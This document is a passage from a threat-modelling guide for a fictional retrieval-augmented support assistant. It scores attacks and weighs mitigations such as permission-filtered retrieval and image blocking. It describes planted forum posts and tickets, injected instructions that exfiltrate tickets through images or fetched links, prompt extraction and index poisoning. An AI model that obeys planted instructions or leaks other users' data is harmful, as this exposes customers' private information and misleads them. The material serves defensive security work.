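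Ranking by impact first relies less on estimates of ease, which are the hardest to make. The team deals with every cell that scores 5 for impact, then those that score 4, and uses ease only to order cells with the same impact. Microsoft's current guidance for AI systems ranks threats by impact. This approach works well when the ease of an attack is unknown or when a new publication could quickly change it. It also fits the advice to assume that attackers will manage to manipulate the model.

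The drawback of ranking strictly by impact is that unlikely disasters come before everyday harm. The example company would spend its first month on the risk of a corrupt language model supplier, which it can do very little about, before dealing with false answers that any customer could plant.

Multiplication is best for a first sort of a long list, to separate the cells that obviously matter from those that obviously don't. It can't support finer distinctions. A cell scored 4 and 3 has a product of 12, but if each score could be off by one, the product could be anything from 6 to 20. The team should therefore group the products into three or four bands and order the cells within each band by impact. Any cell with an impact of 5 needs a separate look, whatever its product.

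The team also has to consider what each safeguard costs and how many cells it improves. Cox warns that a company can't use risk categories to decide how to divide its budget, because they contain neither piece of information. A permission filter might improve dozens of mid-ranked cells, and so be a better use of a month than a safeguard that fixes only the top-ranked cell.

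## A worked threat model for the example assistant

With eight assets, seven adversaries and four entry surfaces, the example company has 224 cells. Scoring them all at ten minutes each would take about 37 hours, much of it spent on attacks that can't happen or that share a fix. The team can narrow the list to twelve cells before scoring any.

The scores below are illustrative guesses about a fictional assistant. A real team would disagree with some of them and should replace them all with its own test results.

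### Removing the cells nobody can use

Starting with pairs of adversary and entry is quickest, because ruling out one pair removes eight cells, one for each asset. "Yes" marks the pairs that stay.

| Adversary | User query | Retrieved document | Tool calls | Rendered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Yes | Yes, through the ticket tool | Adds nothing | No |
| Signed-in customer | Yes | Yes, forum posts and tickets | Adds nothing | No |
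| Outside author of indexed text | Same as a visitor | Yes, when someone copies the text in | Yes, if someone has the page fetched | No |
| Sender of a crafted link | No | No | Yes, the linked page | No |
| Employee with limited rights | Yes | Yes, wiki pages | Adds nothing | No |
| Insider or intruder who can write to the index | Same as an employee | Yes, any passage | Adds nothing | No |
| Compromised supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

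Only the model writes answers, so the rendered output is an entry point only for a compromised supplier. For everyone else it is a way out, which removes six pairs. Four more can be removed because people who paste a link to their own web page only bring text into their own conversation, where they could have typed it. An outside author or a dishonest administrator can also type questions, but that gives them no more than a visitor or an employee has, which removes another two. The last two pairs, both for the sender of a crafted link, can be removed because the example website has no links that fill in a question and the assistant doesn't add fetched pages to its index.

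That leaves 14 pairs, or 112 cells. Going through them by asset removes another 15:

- Nine cells combine the index with people who can't copy or rewrite it. A planted post does change what the index contains, but the harm appears in the answers, so the team counts it there.
- In three cells, someone tries to read other users' questions by typing a question. The assistant shows people only their own conversation.
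- In three cells, someone tries to corrupt answers by typing a question, which misleads only the person typing.

Published methods prune the threat list in a similar way. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) drops corpus poisoning if only trusted administrators can change the data. The example company can't drop it, because customers write part of the corpus. The rule would also remove the insider threat, because it relies on administrators staying trustworthy. The company would do better to keep that threat and give it a low score.

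Nouyep and colleagues filter their catalogue of 41 risks by six properties of the system, such as whether it handles images and where its model runs. For their own example, a shopping search engine, 40 of the 41 risks remain. The filter would remove six for the example assistant, because it reads only text and keeps no memory between conversations. The filter removes so few risks because the properties mostly describe the kind of system rather than who can access each part of it.

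### Merging cells that share a fix

If the team merges cells that the same fix would close, the remaining 97 cells become twelve. Each merged cell takes the highest impact among its members and the ease of the easiest route. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* scores risks in much the same way, using the most plausible path to each risk instead of averaging all paths.

For example, a customer might ask about a restricted wiki page, a visitor might ask about someone's ticket, and an employee might try to find out whether a certain ticket exists. A permission filter would block all of these attempts, so the team needs only one cell for six combinations.

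Planted instructions that steal tickets, hidden context or users' questions also belong together, because all of them need a way to send the data out. The crafted link uses the same routes, but it keeps its own cell because it has an easier fix. The company could allow fetching only in conversations that contain no tickets.

The supplier's 32 cells become one because the company can do little about any of them except give each supplier less data.

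The team should list a false forum post and a false support ticket as separate threats, even though both put a wrong answer in front of customers, because removing forum posts from the index would stop only the first. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels attacks by where they act and which security property they violate, so both threats would get the same label despite this difference.

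Ammann and colleagues' table of 11 risks and 13 countermeasures can help a team find cells to merge. It lists access limits as a countermeasure to leaks, membership inference and planted text, among other risks. But a mark in the table means only that a countermeasure helps with a risk. For example, access limits don't protect against a false post on a forum that everyone may read, so the marks alone aren't enough reason to merge cells.

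### The twelve cells

The ease score is the lowest of the four scores for access, skill, money and number of attempts. If two cells have the same product, the one with the higher impact comes first.

| Threat | Asset | Adversary | Entry | Exit | Impact | Ease | Product | Reason for the ease score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for restricted documents | Wiki pages and tickets | Signed-in customer, also visitors and employees | User query | Text of the answer | 5 | 4 | 20 | Ordinary questions, but many of them |
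| False forum post | Correct answers | Signed-in customer | Retrieved document | Text of the answer | 4 | 5 | 20 | One plainly worded post |
| False ticket | Correct answers | Anonymous visitor, also employees through the wiki | Retrieved document | Text of the answer | 4 | 4 | 16 | Plain words, but perhaps several tries |
| Stolen tickets | Ticket content | Signed-in customer who posts on the forum | Retrieved document | Image or fetched address | 4 | 3 | 12 | An adapted attack and perhaps 27 posts |
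| Running up the bill | Budget | Anonymous visitor | User query | None | 3 | 4 | 12 | A short script and no login |
| Crafted link | The victim's tickets | Sender of the link | Tool calls | Image or fetched address | 3 | 3 | 9 | The victim must paste the link, and the model usually resists |
| Copied-in falsehood | Correct answers | Outside author | Retrieved document | Text of the answer | 4 | 2 | 8 | The author can't choose what people copy |
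| Unwanted tickets | Authority to use tools | Signed-in customer | Retrieved document | New tickets | 2 | 3 | 6 | An adapted attack |
| Blocked answer | Availability | Signed-in customer | Retrieved document | None | 2 | 3 | 6 | Specially built text for each question |
| Rewritten index | The index | Insider or intruder | Retrieved document | Direct copying | 5 | 1 | 5 | Administrator's access |
| Corrupt supplier | Whatever the supplier handles | Compromised supplier | Any | The supplier's own connection | 5 | 1 | 5 | Supplier's access |
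| Leaked instructions | Hidden context | Anonymous visitor | User query | Text of the answer | 1 | 4 | 4 | Published tricks and a few tries |

The figure of 27 posts for stolen tickets comes from the earlier estimate that a planted instruction works on about 2.6% of questions. It assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which a given wording works on either every reader or none.

Seven of the twelve threats enter through a retrieved document. Nouyep and colleagues found a similar concentration in the research literature, where 16 of the 38 attacks they catalogued enter when the system takes in documents. Their catalogue would be a poor substitute for this table because it omits attacks that run up costs and attacks that tools make possible. It also treats attacks one at a time, so it can't represent a planted instruction that leads to a leak through an image.

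Ward and Harguess scored two threats to an assistant that searches a company's internal documents. Disclosure of sensitive information scored 19.5 and poisoning scored 19.88. Their scales differ from the ones used here, so the scores can't be compared, but they also found that the two threats ranked highest, with nearly equal scores.

The rewritten index and the corrupt supplier need separate attention because their impact is 5. For the index, the company could raise an alarm whenever anyone changes a passage without going through the indexer. For suppliers, it could give each connector access to only one source. Both measures require little enough work that the company can adopt them without moving these threats up the list.

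### The top three in full

A customer with an ordinary account asks whether other companies have had trouble restoring large backups. The retrieved passages may include another customer's ticket and a wiki note about a known fault. If the model paraphrases the ticket despite its system instruction, the customer reads private information without using any trick.

One such answer would have an impact of 3. The impact score is 5 because the customer can keep asking, about failed logins, then billing, then data loss, until the answers cover most of the tickets. Ease is 4 because collecting that many answers takes a script, a long series of questions and some persistence when the model declines. The team knows least about how often the model declines, but it can find out in an afternoon by asking a few hundred such questions.

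For the false forum post, the attacker picks a subject that the manual doesn't mention, such as how long the company keeps backups after a customer closes an account. Suppose the company deletes them the same day, but the attacker posts that it keeps them for 90 days. When other customers ask, the assistant finds the post and repeats the figure. Several of them close their accounts before downloading their data and lose it, so the impact is 4.

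This attack needs only a free account and one sentence. The lower of the two earlier estimates gives it a 34% chance of working on a given question. Even at that rate, two posts are enough for an even chance of success, so ease is 5.

The false ticket does the same damage, but the attacker doesn't need an account. A visitor asks the assistant to open a ticket saying that support has confirmed the 90 days. The assistant can then retrieve that ticket in anyone's conversation. Ease is 4 because a ticket usually reads like a question or a complaint, so the model may be less likely to treat it as an answer. This is a guess, which the company should check by planting some tickets on its private copy.

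### Changing one score at a time

Most of these scores could easily be one point too high or too low. The table shows how each product changes if either its impact or its ease alone shifts by one point.

| Threat | Product | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for restricted documents | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| False forum post | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| False ticket | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Stolen tickets | 12 | 8 | 16 |
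| Running up the bill | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Crafted link | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Copied-in falsehood | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Asking for restricted documents and the false forum post stay in the top three whichever single score changes. Their order can change, so the team shouldn't argue about which is first. The false ticket's third place is also uncertain. If its impact is 3, stolen tickets move ahead of it, and a one-point increase in one score for stolen tickets or the bill can bring that threat level with it. The five threats missing from the table never score above 10 points or rank above sixth.

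Some errors would affect several scores at once. Stolen tickets, the crafted link and unwanted tickets all depend on how often the model obeys a planted instruction. If the company chose a weak model, copied attack text might work within a few tries, and the three products would rise to 16, 12 and 8. With a model that almost never obeys, they might fall to 8, 6 and 4. The three threats stay in the same order in both cases, but they move relative to the false answers, which don't depend on the model obeying an instruction.

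The same thing happens in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, which examines a healthcare assistant. Its two highest risks are a wrong diagnosis, scored 20, and wrong medication advice, scored 16. Both scores assume a likelihood of 4 for prompt injection. If that likelihood were 3, the scores would fall to 15 and 12, and the wrong diagnosis would still rank higher.

A one-point difference in a score can matter much more when a method sorts its results into named levels. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) assessed attacks that reach users of Google's Gemini assistants through emails, shared files and calendar invitations in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They rated ten of 14 threats as high or worse. They then estimated how much harder a set of safeguards would make the attacks, and concluded that no risk would remain above medium.

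Their likelihood score is the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the user's involvement. With the safeguards in place, the average is

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

An attack counts as "unlikely" if its average is below 1.2. If any one factor were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, making the attacks "moderately likely" and raising six of the 14 threats from medium to high. The safeguards may well be good, but the reassuring result depends on none of the six judgements being a point too low.

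### Three changes, one at a time

Ward and Harguess also re-scored their two threats after adding safeguards. Disclosure fell to 10.41 and poisoning to 6.94. They applied all the safeguards together, so the figures don't show which ones lowered the scores. A company that can afford only one project this quarter needs to know the effect of each safeguard separately. Ward and Harguess also left attacks on a live system for future research.

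The example company is considering three mitigations: retrieving documents under the asker's permissions, blocking remote images in answers, and removing forum posts from the index. The table also includes a stricter version of the image blocking. The other seven threats have the same scores throughout.

| Threat | Now | Asker's permissions | No remote images | No remote images, and the tool fetches only pasted addresses | No forum posts |
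|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for restricted documents | 20 | 6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False forum post | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Gone |
| False ticket | 16 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Stolen tickets | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Crafted link | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

**Retrieval under the asker's permissions** has the largest effect. An outsider can now get restricted documents only if a page has wrong or outdated permissions, so impact falls to 3 and ease to 2. A false ticket can reach only its author and the support staff, but a support agent might still pass the false figure on to a customer, so the team scores it 3 for both impact and ease.

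The score for stolen tickets stays at 12 because a support agent's conversation can still contain tickets next to a planted post. With the filter, far fewer conversations contain other people's tickets, but the score doesn't show this because the ease scale counts the attacker's posts, not the readers. The threat also becomes more important, because today a thief would simply ask for the tickets, but after the change a planted post is the easiest way left to get them. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* warns that when a company hardens the easiest path, another path becomes the easiest and sets the score.

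Customers will occasionally miss an answer because it is in someone else's ticket and the support team hasn't turned it into a public article. Staff will lose access only to material they had no right to see, although some will complain when the filter exposes a mistake in their permissions.

Blocking remote images alone doesn't change any score, because a planted instruction can just as easily make the assistant put a ticket's text in a web address and open it with the fetching tool. The company should still block the images, but it shouldn't report the problem as solved.

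If the tool is also limited to opening addresses that the user has pasted, the attacker needs someone to click on a link. If the model follows the attacker's instructions 3% of the time and one user in ten clicks, the attack works 0.3% of the time. The attacker then needs about 230 attempts for an even chance of success, so ease falls to 2. Users still see the manual's own pictures but lose those from other sites, such as screenshots in forum posts, and they have to paste the second page of a long error report themselves.

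**Removing forum posts** eliminates one of the two highest threats and leaves the others unchanged. Attackers who can no longer use the forum can put the same falsehood or instruction in a ticket. Users lose more from this change than from the others, because the forum often has the only answer to an unusual problem. The company could measure the loss by counting how many answers to 200 recent questions relied entirely on forum posts. Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards can reduce a system's accuracy or speed but do not assess this, so a team can't look up the loss in their table.

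A milder version would exclude forum posts only from answers about backups, billing and security. A false post could then cause inconvenience but rarely lasting damage. With an impact of 2 and an ease of 5, the threat would score 10.

Together, the permission filter and the removal of forum posts lower the highest score in the table from 20 to 12. Either one alone leaves a threat at 20. If the company can do only one, it should choose the filter, which improves two of the top three threats and blocks almost nothing that users should have. Wrong answers will then be the main problem, and research offers the least help with them. Of the 12 risks to a system's answers in Nouyep and colleagues' catalogue, three, including conflicts between retrieved passages, have no documented countermeasure.

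### What each starting point would have missed

A team that used only one of the four starting points would have produced a different list. The last column is a judgement about a hurried team, since a careful team might find every threat from any starting point.

| Starting point | Threats at the top | Threat it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Asking for restricted documents, rewritten index, corrupt supplier | False ticket |
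| Attackers | False forum post, then whatever else a visitor or customer can do | Copied-in falsehood |
| Data flow | False forum post, false ticket, crafted link | Unwanted tickets |
| Failure | Stolen tickets, crafted link, unwanted tickets | False forum post |

If the team started from the assets, it would rank threats by how much it could lose, so the three with an impact of 5 would come first. It would list correct answers as an asset and probably see the forum as a threat to them. It would be less likely to notice that the ticket tool lets a stranger write to the corpus, because a list of possible losses doesn't show who can write there.

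A team that started with the attackers would rank them by how easily they can reach the assistant, with visitors and customers first and the supplier last. It would rank leaked instructions too high, because anyone can try to extract them. It would probably overlook the stranger whose error log a customer pastes into a ticket, because that person has no account.

The data-flow diagram would show forum posts, tickets and fetched pages entering the prompt, which makes it the best of the four for finding planted text. But it would also show the assistant opening tickets as an intended data flow, without distinguishing unwanted tickets from wanted ones. Unwanted tickets are a minor example of giving a model too much power, a problem that all three methods in the earlier trial missed.

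If the team started from failure, it would ask what a fooled model could do and trace each way data could leave the system. This approach puts stolen tickets first and leads directly to the rules about images and fetching. It handles the false forum post badly, because that attack works even when the model follows its instructions.

With little effort, the example company could combine two of them, using the data-flow diagram to find most of the routes and the asset list to see which ones matter. Nouyep and colleagues take a related approach by giving each role a different view of one shared catalogue, so people in one role can still find what another role's view hides. The view for architects hides risks and impact, while the one for data protection officers hides attacks and weaknesses.

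### When to revise the model

The twelve cells describe the assistant as it is today. The following changes should send the team back to them.

| Change | What to look at again |
|---|---|
| A new data source | Who can write to it, who may read it, and every threat that enters through a retrieved document |
| A new tool, or a new ability in an old one | Every exit, including what other systems do after the call |
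| A new model, embedding model or retriever | The ease of every threat that uses planted text |
| Links that fill in questions, stored answers, or memory between conversations | The cells the team removed as impossible |
| New groups of users | The impact scores and the list of adversaries |
| A supplier's new terms or functions | The supplier's cell, and the data each supplier receives |
| A published attack on a similar assistant | The skill scores |

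The team should write down why it removed each cell, because a new feature can make the reason false. If the company adds links that fill in a question, the eight cells that combine the crafted link with the user query apply again. If the assistant starts reusing stored answers, someone who types a question may be able to mislead other people.

Published assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot include several of these triggers. Most are data protection impact assessments, which European privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. They cover more than attacks, but they also need updating as the product changes. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, drafted one for its own pilot with about 30 users and planned to revise it before a wider rollout (ICO, 2024).

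*Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), by the Danish government agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, covers an internal support chat for staff, among other uses, but excludes any use in which citizens talk to Copilot themselves. Opening the chat to the public would therefore require a new assessment. One of the document's 11 risks is that Microsoft might change its terms or the product's functions in a way that harms people's rights. The agencies issued a second version less than three months after the first.

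A company can also miss a change, so it needs a review date as well as a list of triggers. In December 2024, a Dutch assessment for schools and universities found four high risks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reduced two of them to medium after Microsoft made changes, and planned another review after six months. It rated nine other risks as low, but only for institutions that follow its recommendations, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing. An institution that later restores that access changes its own risk, even if Microsoft changes nothing.

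The next reassessment came in May 2026. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), written for Microsoft, reports that the two medium risks remained, one concerning how long Microsoft keeps diagnostic data and the other the accuracy of Copilot's answers. The example company should likewise schedule a repeat of its planted-post test for six months ahead, even if nobody has reported a change.
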